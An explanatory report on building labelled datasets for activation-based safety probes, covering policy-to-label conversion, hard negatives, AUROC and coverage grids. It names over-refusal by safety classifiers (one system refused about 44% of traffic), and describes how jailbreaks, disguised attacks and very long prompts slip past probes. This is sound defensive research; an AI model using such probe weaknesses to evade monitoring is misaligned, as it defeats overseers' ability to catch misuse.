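# Building a dataset for training safety probes: covering what a policy allows and forbids, and avoiding topic shortcuts

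## What is a safety probe, and what must its training data teach it?

A safety probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to detect content that a policy forbids. The policy is the developer's written rules for which requests and answers are allowed. As the model reads a request or writes an answer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe turns these activations into a score and raises a flag if the score is high enough.

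Developers also train their models to refuse forbidden requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current refusal training too fragile to rely on alone. This concern has led to interest in monitors that check the traffic while the model is in use.

A probe learns a policy only from examples labelled as allowed or disallowed. Phishing, for example, means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords. A sensible policy forbids a request for a phishing email but allows a request for a handout that trains staff to recognise phishing emails, although the two requests share most of their vocabulary. The training data must teach the probe to tell such requests apart, and carelessly assembled data will teach it something easier, such as flagging any mention of phishing.

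### From tokens to a flag

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces an activation vector, usually thousands of numbers long. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias:

*score = w · x + b*

Here *x* is the activation vector, *w* the list of weights and *b* the bias. If a vector had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and a bias of −0.3, the score would be 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5.

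That is the score of one token. An aggregation rule combines the scores of all the tokens into one score for the text, and the choice of rule can determine whether the text is flagged. If four tokens score −1.1, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.6, and the developer flags everything above 1, the text is flagged when the rule takes the maximum (2.0) but not when it takes the average (0.5). Many probes also convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the threshold. The developer decides whether a flag blocks the answer, sends the exchange to a slower and better classifier, or does something else.

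During training, an optimiser adjusts the probe's parameters until disallowed examples tend to score high and allowed ones low. The language model itself doesn't change. Kramár and colleagues used activations from one layer in the middle of the model, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. Some probes place a small neural network before the final score. In every version, the optimiser receives only activations and labels, not the reasons for the labels.

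### Why developers use probes

Safety probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap. The obvious alternative is to have a second language model read every exchange, but Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the bill if the second model is as capable as the first. A smaller monitor costs less, but the expense is still significant. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost.

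A probe avoids most of this because it reuses activations the model already computed to produce its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates the difference for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, assuming 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes need six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language-model monitors of comparable accuracy.

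AI developers now use probes in public products. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues of Google DeepMind reported that their findings had informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses a probe as a first filter. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and that the two together flagged 0.05%. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also deploying probes to catch misuse of Claude in cybersecurity, and expected friction for legitimate security researchers.

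### Subject, harmfulness and breach

That friction arises because attackers and defenders discuss the same subjects, so a classifier that detects the subject will stop both. A classifier can instead target the harmfulness of a request or the breach of a particular policy. It helps to distinguish these three targets because their labels differ.

A subject classifier identifies what a text is about. OpenAI has deliberately used one as the first tier of its biology safeguards, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. This tier only determines whether content relates to biology, which OpenAI does not treat as a violation in itself. A classifier that uses more compute then assesses the biology-related content.

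Harmfulness is a judgement about consequences that people can make without consulting a policy. McKenzie and colleagues targeted a related concept, "high-stakes" interactions, in which the text indicates that significant harm might follow. A worried question about chest pain could well count as high-stakes, but no reasonable policy forbids it.

Whether something counts as a breach depends on the rule. In a chemistry example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college homework but not with making the chemicals under the strictest international controls. In security, Anthropic prohibits maliciously compromising computers and networks but supports searching for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. Both security activities involve the same subject, and the owner's consent determines which is allowed.

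Phishing shows how the labels can differ. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explicitly forbids using the company's AI tools to facilitate phishing, but allows Google to make exceptions on educational and other grounds. The table compares a policy like this with one that covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the rules behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* do.

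| Request | About phishing? | Harmful? | Breach of a policy against phishing, with educational exceptions? | Breach of a weapons-only policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email that poses as a bank to collect passwords | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A handout that trains staff to recognise phishing | Yes | No | No | No |
| A mock phishing email for a company's yearly staff exercise | Yes | Depends on its use | Depends on how the exception reads | No |
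| A recipe for lentil soup | No | No | No | No |

Two careful people who both understand phishing could label the mock email differently, because the rule doesn't cover that case clearly. The last column also matters, because a probe for the weapons policy that flags a request for a phishing email has made a false alarm, even if the request is unpleasant.

Whether a request is allowed may depend on facts that are not in the text. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes verification programmes through which approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can get adjusted safeguards, so the same words can be acceptable from one account and not from another. A probe that receives only the conversation cannot check whether the user is approved. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes on harmful and harmless requests about shared topics, therefore limits its target to the request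 as expressed and leaves out hidden intent and real-world authorisation. Training labels need the same limit, because otherwise the probe would be trained to make distinctions that it cannot make from its input.

### Cues, shortcuts and hard negatives

Suppose a training set contains a thousand requests for phishing emails, labeled disallowed, and a thousand ordinary requests for recipes, travel plans and homework help, labeled allowed. The word "phishing" and the subject of email security then correlate with the disallowed label, though neither determines whether the policy allows a request. Such a word or subject is a topic cue. A probe that detects the subject will separate this data almost perfectly.

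It will then flag the staff handout. A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data by relying on a topic cue and fails when the cue no longer predicts the label. A probe that depends on the word "phishing" can also miss a phishing request that doesn't use it, such as a request for "a note from payroll that gets Maria to type in her password".

The staff handout is a hard negative, an allowed example that closely resembles a disallowed one. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect such examples, including requests to explain a famous past breach, review code for weaknesses, and help learners on educational security platforms. A matched pair consists of an allowed and a disallowed example that differ only in the detail that determines whether the policy allows them. For example, "Write an email that poses as the bank and asks for the reader's password" could be paired with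 "Write an email from the bank that warns the reader never to share a password".

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in a set independent of the training data. Topic shortcuts may not explain all of these false positives, because the paper also found that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not transfer to another.

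A distribution shift is any difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is later used on. The difference can be in prompt length rather than topic. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple averaging probe on short prompts, and it missed about 14% of short cyber attack requests and 99% of those inside very long prompts. Averaging dilutes a harmful passage when hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens surround it. A shift in topic occurs when a company's security team starts using a model whose probe's training data included only recipes and travel plans as allowed text. The team's legitimate requests then expose a shortcut the probe learned in training, which is to flag text because it is about security.

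### Measuring a probe

Suppose a probe scores nine requests. The four disallowed requests score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The five allowed requests score 0.7 (the staff handout), 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The developer flags every request that scores above 0.5.

The true positive rate is the share of disallowed examples that the probe flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of allowed examples that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Both rates depend on the threshold. If the threshold were 0.75, the probe would not flag the handout, but it would flag only half of the disallowed examples.

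AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random disallowed example scores above a random allowed one, with ties counted as half. The four disallowed and five allowed requests make 20 pairs. The disallowed requests at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five allowed requests, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.4 scores above three and ties with one. The total is 17.5 out of 20, an AUROC of 0.875. A perfect ranking gives 1, and chance gives 0.5.

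AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a probe that detects only the topic can still score well. Suppose the test set has 100 disallowed requests for phishing emails and 1,000 allowed requests, 100 of which are about phishing awareness. The probe gives everything about phishing the same high score and everything else a low one. Each disallowed request scores higher than 900 allowed ones and ties with the other 100, so the AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold that catches a phishing request also flags all 100 awareness requests, a false positive rate of 10%. A second probe might rank 95 of the disallowed requests above every allowed one and the other five below them all. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it can catch 95% of the disallowed requests with no false positives.

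Low false positive rates matter because most traffic is innocent. If one request in 10,000 breaks the policy, a million requests contain 100 breaches, and a probe with a 1% false positive rate raises about 10,000 false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to performance at low false positive rates. They preferred it to the true positive rate at one fixed false positive rate, which they found too noisy. Log-space AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, in their case from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. On a scale where a perfect probe scores 1, the better probe scores 0.95 and the subject detector scores 0, counting only the false positive rates that an actual threshold can reach.

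Real monitors show the same gap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that uses both activations and observable signals. It reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset, but caught only 64% of the cases it should have flagged when its threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate. Different probes can also have nearly the same AUROC on easy data. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), with 100 examples per class, every training setting produced an AUROC of about 1 on held-out parts of the same data, even though the resulting probes differed.

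### What "policy-grade" means

In this report, "policy-grade" describes data that is labelled against a written policy, covers both sides of each boundary in that policy, and can be used to measure an error rate. The term is not a recognised standard. A collection of prompts labelled "harmful" or "harmless" without a rule for assigning the labels does not qualify, even if every label looks reasonable.

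Some evidence suggests that the written rule affects the probe's performance. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes that score a text as it unfolds did relatively worse on general high-stakes data than on biological and chemical data. They suspect the cause was the loosely specified rules behind the general data, which no expert had validated. But the general examples were also about a tenth as long, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was the cause.

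Measuring a low false positive rate requires many allowed examples. With only five, the lowest nonzero rate a developer can observe is 20%. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 independent allowed examples with no false alarms. Even then, the claim holds only for traffic like those examples, so testing on 3,000 recipes would not measure the error rate on documents like the staff handout.

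## How does a written policy become labelled examples?

A policy sets out general rules, but a probe learns from labels on particular texts. To produce those labels, a developer lists what the policy permits and restricts, splits the list into rules that a labeller can check one at a time, decides what span of text each label covers, and writes guidance for borderline cases. Labellers then assign the labels, and any disagreements are settled. An error at any of these steps ends up in the training data, where the probe learns it, or in the test data, where it distorts the measured error rate.

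### From categories to single rules

Labellers need to know what a policy allows as well as what it forbids. OpenAI wrote both into the categories for its 2022 moderation classifier, which needed the same kind of data as a probe. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Three of these have subcategories for acceptable content. The hate category, for example, allows people to quote someone's hateful remark in order to comment on it. The paper reports that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement between labellers.

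Anthropic took this further in January 2025 by generating training data directly from such lists. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guard Claude against misuse related to weapons of mass destruction. Their policy, which they call a constitution, lists categories of permitted and restricted content in natural language. The published example, on chemical weapons, restricts subjects such as acquiring or producing the chemicals under the strictest international controls.

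The permitted list in that constitution has three parts:

- harmless chemistry, such as the properties of household chemicals
- harmful content unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams
- harmless content unrelated to chemistry, such as making a sandwich

Phishing is on the permitted list because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. Some harmless entries on the permitted list share wording with the restricted list. For example, "scaling up production" is restricted when it concerns controlled chemicals and permitted when it concerns agriculture.

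Categories like these are still too broad for consistent labelling. He and colleagues had a language model break the chemical constitution into self-contained rules, each with a single prohibition or guideline. A phishing policy might break down like this:

1. Do not write a message that poses as a real person or organisation to collect passwords.
2. Explaining how such messages work, or how to recognise them, is allowed.
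3. As an exception to rule 1, a mock message is allowed if the request describes an exercise for an organisation's own staff.

A labeller can answer yes or no to each rule and record which one determined the label. Rule 3 also settles how to label the mock phishing email, which two careful people could otherwise label differently. The rule depends only on what the request describes, because neither the labeller nor the probe can check whether the exercise is real.

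### What the label covers

A label can apply to the request, the answer or the whole exchange, and the choice can change the verdict.

| Exchange | Request | Answer | Whole exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for an email that poses as a bank, and the model refuses | Disallowed | Allowed | Depends on the guidance |
| The user asks for the same email, and the model writes it | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
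| The user asks how to recognise phishing, and the model writes a ready-to-send fake bank email | Allowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| The user asks for a staff handout, and the model writes one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Sharma et al. trained separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The output classifier predicts at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. He et al. instead gave each exchange a single label. This takes less work than labelling passages, and the labeller can judge an answer in light of the request. But the label doesn't show where in the exchange the breach occurs, and their exchanges about weapons averaged around 3,000 tokens.

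The refused request in the first row needs an explicit labelling rule. The exchange is allowed if the policy covers only what the model produces, but disallowed if it also covers attempts. A dataset that mixes the two conventions will give contradictory labels to nearly identical texts.

Guidance on borderline cases works best when a labeller can apply it without guessing. For example, under the instructions that Sharma and colleagues wrote for their input classifier, any attempt to teach the model a cipher counts as harmful, whatever the hidden content. Labellers can apply that rule consistently, although it also forbids a harmless puzzle for children. If the developer considers that too strict, changing the rule is better than letting labellers make their own exceptions, which would make the data inconsistent.

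Few developers will foresee every borderline case. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous examples and cases where outside labellers disagreed with the company's auditors. They then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

### Generating examples from a constitution

With a constitution, a developer can produce labelled examples without judging each one by hand. The method of Sharma and colleagues starts with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The steps are as follows:

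1. The helpful-only model writes requests that span the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each request.
3. Another model, working from a prompt, removes accidental refusals.
4. The developers create further versions of the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and applying known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. They also combine these changes.
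5. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, which Anthropic collected from outside contractors rather than from its users.

The changes in step 4 are meant to preserve the meaning, so each new version keeps the original's label. A text's label generally comes from the instruction that produced it, which makes large datasets affordable. But the label is wrong whenever the generator doesn't follow the instruction, which is why step 3 matters. For instance, if the generator refuses when asked for a harmful answer, the dataset gains a refusal labelled as harmful.

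Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with automated red teaming, in which a language model invents new attacks. Many attacks that seemed to succeed did not produce an answer to the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what an unrestricted model would have written. They added a roughly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, and the two sets together made up less than 2% of the training data.

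They left this data out of a later system because the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the restricted categories and added noise. Allowed examples near the boundary are valuable only if someone has checked that they are allowed.

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI had a similar experience when they generated twice as many synthetic texts as they had labelled examples and assumed that each text matched its prompt. Adding these texts to the training data hurt performance. They improved results on rare categories by generating smaller batches and sending them to labellers. They already had a large, carefully labelled dataset and were working with GPT-3, so a developer who starts without labelled data and uses a current model may fare better. Their result is still a good reason to check a sample before trusting labels that come from prompts.

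#### What the permitted list contributes

Sharma and colleagues tested whether specifying permitted content helps by training classifiers with and without examples generated from the permitted list, keeping the general pool of harmless text in both cases. Including the examples improved robustness, the ability to catch attacks, by more than 40%.

Training on allowed examples helps a classifier catch disallowed requests. The paper's explanation is that these examples help the classifier recognise the harmless requests used to set the threshold. Suppose a developer tests on 1,000 allowed requests and accepts at most 10 false alarms. If the classifier gives high scores to 50 chemistry homework questions, the developer must raise the threshold above at least 40 of them, and the classifier then misses every harmful request that scores below the new threshold. If the classifier has learned to give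 homework low scores, the developer can set a lower threshold and catch more harmful requests.

The team also removed the three parts of the permitted list one at a time. Each removal reduced performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single part mattered most for both classifiers. Examples of harmful content that the policy doesn't cover, such as phishing in this case, therefore seem worth including. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false positives by adding permitted categories that an earlier version had wrongly flagged and retraining with them.

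The first system, which the team built mainly to resist attacks, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version for the same domain had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, and the chemical-weapons version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. To improve the system, the team enlarged the permitted list, but it also changed the thresholds, the augmentation and the amount of training data, so we can't tell how much the list contributed.

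The chemical-weapons classifiers still wrongly flagged 26.05% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, compared with 1.50% of those from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. Sharma and colleagues attribute these errors to the classifiers' limited ability, since larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. The permitted list may also have contributed, because it leans towards everyday and school chemistry.

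These classifiers are fine-tuned language models, but the same data can train probes. He et al. trained probes on data generated from the rules they extracted from the chemical constitution. They combined each rule with an invented expert or amateur persona and a situation, such as a role-play or an appeal to authority, then generated a harmful and a harmless request for each combination.

### Who should assign the labels?

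Domain experts, crowd workers and language models can label texts against a policy. Some developers might also be tempted to use the target model's refusals as labels.

Experts are most useful when the label depends on technical knowledge, for example when judging whether a chemistry question goes beyond coursework. They are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for writing rules, deciding difficult cases and checking other people's labels.

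Crowd workers can apply rules that need no special knowledge, for example by judging whether an email falsely claims to be from a bank. Their consistency depends heavily on the instructions. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions made labellers rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels confused the model.

#### Language models that read the policy

A language model can label far more text than people can, provided it applies the policy correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model had to list every rule that the conversation violated. The simplest policies contain about 16 independent rules each. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. The hardest policies use invented concepts,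 so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety rules.

GPT-5.5, the best model overall, found exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases at the simplest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest.

Those figures understate how well language models would assign a single allowed-or-disallowed label. The average conversation violates about six rules, and a labeller who misses one still gives the right label. A more lenient measure takes every rule listed as violated by the model or in the answer key, and gives the share that appear in only one of the two lists. For GPT-5.5 this was 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8% at the three levels.

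The answer key will also contain some errors. Three language models voted on each rule, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. If 1% of the rule labels were wrong at random, about 15% of the 16-rule cases would contain at least one error, and a perfect model would be marked wrong on all of those cases.

The kind of mistake matters more for a safety probe. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without checking who had said something or whether the speaker had denied it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a quotation or a denial as the chatbot endorsing the forbidden behaviour. Such errors in the labels would teach a probe the topic shortcut the dataset is meant to prevent, and a test set labelled by the same model would not reveal the problem.

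Splitting a policy into single rules can help, especially if the policy has many exceptions. Asking about one rule at a time and supplying the relevant parts of the policy raised GPT-5.5's exact matches on policies with exceptions from 35.3% to 51.5%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model designed to apply policies supplied by its users, improved from 2.0% to 42.3%. But GPT-5.5's exact matches fell from 54.0% to 47.8% on the simplest policies and barely changed on the hardest.

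#### The target model's own refusals

Labelling requests as disallowed only when the model refuses them would miss the ones the probe exists to catch, which are those the model fails to refuse. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers blocked only 14% of held-out jailbreak attempts. Labels based on its refusals would have marked the other 86% as allowed. The model also refused 3.6% of a sample of 1,000 chemistry-related user conversations, most of which were presumably harmless.

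*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last formatting token before the answer begins.

At each position, they computed one average activation for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then compared these averages with the activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations were mostly closer to the average that matched the instruction's harmfulness. Just before the answer, this pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

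In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. The model normally answered no, but it tended to answer yes when they pushed its activations in the direction associated with harmfulness. It still tended to answer no when they used the direction associated with refusal instead. This is better evidence than the groupings alone, because it shows that the two directions affect behaviour differently.

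A probe trained on refusal labels could therefore fit its data by detecting that the model is about to refuse. Such a probe would mostly flag requests the model would refuse anyway, and miss many that the model would answer.

A model's own sense of harmfulness may not match the policy, so labels based on it wouldn't solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers built from a safety-trained model performed worse than those built from its base model. They suspect that safety training gives a model a broader idea of harm, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with a narrow policy. Classifiers built from a helpful-only model also performed worse than those built from the base model, so safety training was not the only kind of training that hurt performance.

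### Audits and disagreements

Someone other than the labeller should check a sample of the labels. A random sample is a weak check when breaches are rare. Markov and colleagues found that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so a labeller who marked everything as allowed would agree with a perfect auditor 99.96% of the time.

For each category, they instead audited 10 examples that labellers had marked as undesired and 10 that the current model rated as more likely than not to be undesired. The first group reveals examples that labellers wrongly marked as undesired, and the second reveals undesired examples that they missed. Auditing each category separately also shows which labellers need retraining and on what.

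They also used the classifier to find errors in its own training data. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. They flagged every example where the model disagreed with the label. If an audit of a sample found that more than 30% were mislabelled, they relabelled all the flagged examples.

Some disagreements come from carelessness, and a second look settles them, but others reveal a gap in the policy. If labellers split three to two on the mock phishing email, a majority vote produces a label but leaves the next labeller with the same doubt. The developer should decide the rule, add it to the guidance and relabel similar examples.

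It is better to keep disputed cases in a separate test set, and report results on them separately, than to discard them. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how high the stakes were in each text on a scale from 1 to 10, removed texts with scores from 4 to 7 or model confidence below 8 out of 10, and checked subsets of the rest by hand. Removing these texts gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the cases closest to the boundary, so a probe will tend to look more accurate on the remaining examples than it would on real traffic.

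#### Do loose rules make probes worse?

The probes of He and colleagues did relatively worse on the general high-stakes data, which came from McKenzie and colleagues. He and colleagues suspect that the data's loose rules and shorter texts contributed, since shorter texts give a probe less evidence to accumulate. With Llama 3.1 8B, their best probe roughly matched a fine-tuned language model on biology, with a log-space AUROC of 82.15% against 82.40%. It did better on chemistry (76.33% against 66.39%) but worse on the general data (66.50% against 74.00%).

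Their detailed results suggest that loose rules can't be the full explanation. The same probe scored 91% on one of the six general test sets and 25% on another, although GPT-4o had labelled the examples in both as high- or low-stakes. A direct test would be to have experts relabel the same short texts under a more precise rule, then retrain the probe. Text length couldn't explain any improvement, because the texts would be the same.

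### How label errors limit what a test can measure

Even a small number of wrong labels can make a low false positive rate impossible to measure. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 examples labelled "allowed", but 10 of them are really disallowed. A perfect probe flags only those 10 of the 1,000. Because they are labelled "allowed", they count as false positives, and the measured false positive rate is 1% although the true rate is zero.

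If the target is 0.1%, the probe can flag only one example. The developer would have to raise the threshold until the probe missed nine of the ten real breaches. The labelling errors can also make a worse probe look better. A probe that misses five of the ten breaches would show a rate of 0.5%, half that of the perfect probe. To measure a rate of 0.1%, the developer needs the share of wrong labels among the allowed examples to be well below 0.1%.

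Random user traffic may come close to this without any labelling, at least for a narrow policy. If 0.04% of prompts break the rule, as with self-harm in OpenAI's sample, those breaches still equal 40% of a 0.1% target. Hard negatives are more likely to be mislabelled because they resemble forbidden requests. For a test set of 895 harmless chemistry questions from real users, He and colleagues had Claude check each candidate, then inspected the questions by hand.

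The developer can find remaining errors efficiently by reviewing every example labelled as allowed that the probe flags, since there should be few of them. But this corrects only the errors that count against the probe. If a disallowed example is mislabelled as allowed and the probe misses it, the label stays wrong and the miss counts as a correct prediction. The developer should therefore also review a random sample of unflagged examples, without showing the reviewers the probe's scores.

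Wrong labels in the disallowed set limit the measured true positive rate in the same way. If 5 of 100 examples labelled disallowed are really allowed, a perfect probe appears to catch only 95%.

### Keeping labels up to date

A label is correct only under a particular version of the policy. *SafePyramid*, for example, pairs the same conversation with several policies, and an exception in one can allow what another forbids. Each example should therefore include its verdict, the rule behind it, the version of the policy and guidance, and the person or model that assigned the label.

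Suppose the first version of a phishing policy forbids all messages that pose as a real organisation, and the second adds an exception for staff exercises. If the dataset records which rule decided each label, the developer can find every example labelled disallowed under the original rule and relabel only those. Without these records, someone has to search the whole dataset, and any mock phishing emails they miss will train the probe on the old rule.

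Changes to the guidance need a version number too, because labellers may treat a borderline case differently after a calibration session like those at OpenAI, even though the policy has not changed.

Generated data is easier to update, because the developer can revise a category and generate new examples from it. Sharma and colleagues found that they could quickly adapt their classifiers this way when they noticed weaknesses, without collecting data by hand. The developer also needs to revise the test set. If the old probe has a false positive rate of 0.2% under the old policy and the new probe has 0.3% under the new policy, the developer can't tell which probe is better without testing both against the same version of the policy.

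## Which allowed and disallowed cases must the dataset cover?

A probe may fail on kinds of requests that are missing from its training data, even if every label is correct. For example, a phishing dataset might contain thousands of English requests but no French, fiction or long conversations. A test set with the same gaps would not reveal these failures. To find the gaps, a developer can build a coverage grid, a table that counts the examples for each combination of content and form.

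### The coverage grid

The grid's rows describe content (the policy rule, label and subject), and its columns describe form, such as conversation length or language. The grid below uses invented counts for the three-rule phishing policy from the previous section. An example counts in every column that applies to it, so a short story in French counts under both "Not in English" and "Fiction".

| Content | Label | Single turn | Several turns | Long context | Not in English | Expert wording | Fiction | Code |
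|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing message (rule 1) | Disallowed | 600 | 150 | 50 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Explaining or recognising phishing (rule 2) | Allowed | 500 | 0 | 40 | 90 | 200 | 0 | 60 |
| Mock message for a staff exercise (rule 3) | Allowed | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | – | 30 |
| Genuine business email | Allowed | 300 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Unrelated subjects | Allowed | 900 | 300 | 100 | 250 | 150 | 120 | 200 |

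An empty cell matters most when the same column contains examples with the opposite label. Here, every multi-turn conversation about phishing is disallowed. A probe can fit this data by treating any extended discussion of phishing as a breach, and it may then flag an employee who asks follow-up questions about a suspicious email. Fiction has the same problem, which the developer could fix by adding allowed requests such as "Write a scene in which Maria realises the email isn't from her bank".

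A gap on the disallowed side causes the opposite error. If the 70 phishing requests that involve code were missing, every request involving code in the dataset would be allowed, so the probe might miss a request to build a fake login page. The dash marks a combination the developer has ruled out, because a mock email in a novel isn't a staff exercise.

Fiction and games are easy to overlook. He and colleagues found that most of their probes flagged harmless questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which players spread a virtual disease. For a separate test set, they built a small coverage grid of allowed text by combining about 64 biology terms with 12 innocent contexts, including crossword clues, typo corrections and code comments. A language model wrote a request for every combination, and the team kept the 448 that a second model rated as clearly innocent.

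### How many examples does a cell need?

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents algorithms that find the gaps in a table like this. A pattern is a combination of values that can leave some attributes open. "French" is a pattern, and "French staff exercises" is a narrower one. A pattern is uncovered if the number of examples that match it is below a threshold the user sets. The algorithms list only the broadest uncovered patterns, because a dataset with too few French examples must also have too few French stories. An expert then removes unrealistic combinations.

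They suggest a threshold of about 30 examples, a rule of thumb from statistics that also fitted their experiments. Applying it to every full combination soon requires a very large dataset. For example, five content rows, two conversation types (single-turn and multi-turn), two lengths, five languages, two levels of expertise, and three framings (plain, fiction and code) make 600 combinations, which would need 18,000 examples.

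Asudeh and colleagues suggest covering every combination of a limited number of attributes, which requires fewer examples. If the developer requires only that each pair of values, such as "French" with "staff exercise", has 30 examples, 750 well-chosen examples are enough, because each example counts towards many pairs. Some combinations of three or more values, such as French staff exercises that involve code, may still be missing.

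Thirty examples in a cell are enough to reveal a serious failure, but too few to establish a low error rate. If a probe flags none of 30 allowed examples, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate in that cell is still almost 10%.

A grid also covers only the dimensions its designers thought of. McKenzie and colleagues generated 8,000 training examples across more than 40 topics, and varied the user's role, tone, language, style and length. They created high-stakes and low-stakes situations in pairs so both labels would appear across the grid. Their probes scored an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out examples generated the same way, but averaged about 0.916 on six outside datasets. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

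The outside datasets included multi-turn conversations and software tool use, which the training grid lacked. They also differed in other ways, and some of their labels were debatable, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the missing forms. But adding as few as 32 examples from the kind of data the probe would face improved its performance, so it makes sense to read a sample of real traffic before choosing the columns.

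### What Google DeepMind's dataset covered

Google DeepMind's study of cyber misuse shows how a developer might fill such a grid for a commercial model. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose a difficult subject, because attackers' requests resemble those of defenders and, to a lesser degree, everyday coding requests. Their data included:

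- **Ordinary short prompts.** These came from user traffic, with personal information removed, and from other harmless datasets.
- **Short hard negatives.** Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled these harmless security requests.
- **Multi-turn hard negatives.** These synthetic conversations about security resemble attacks that unfold over several turns, but they never turn malicious.
- **Short and multi-turn attacks.** Experts selected and labelled the short ones. The multi-turn ones are synthetic conversations that begin innocently and become explicitly malicious.
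- **Disguised attacks.** The team applied known jailbreaks to short attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide others inside stories, a method it calls automated red teaming.
- **Long contexts.** The team surrounded harmless and harmful requests with public code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The table shows how the team used each type, with the number of examples where the paper's appendix gives one.

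| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1,206 | 8,283 | 33,132 |
| Short hard negatives | Yes, no count given | No | Yes, no count given |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes, no count given | No | Yes, no count given |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | No | 812 |
| Short attacks | 1,928 | 483 | 918 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 41 | No | 320 |
| Long attacks | No | No | 436 |
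| Known jailbreaks | No | No | 17,108 |
| Automated red teaming | No | No | 431 |

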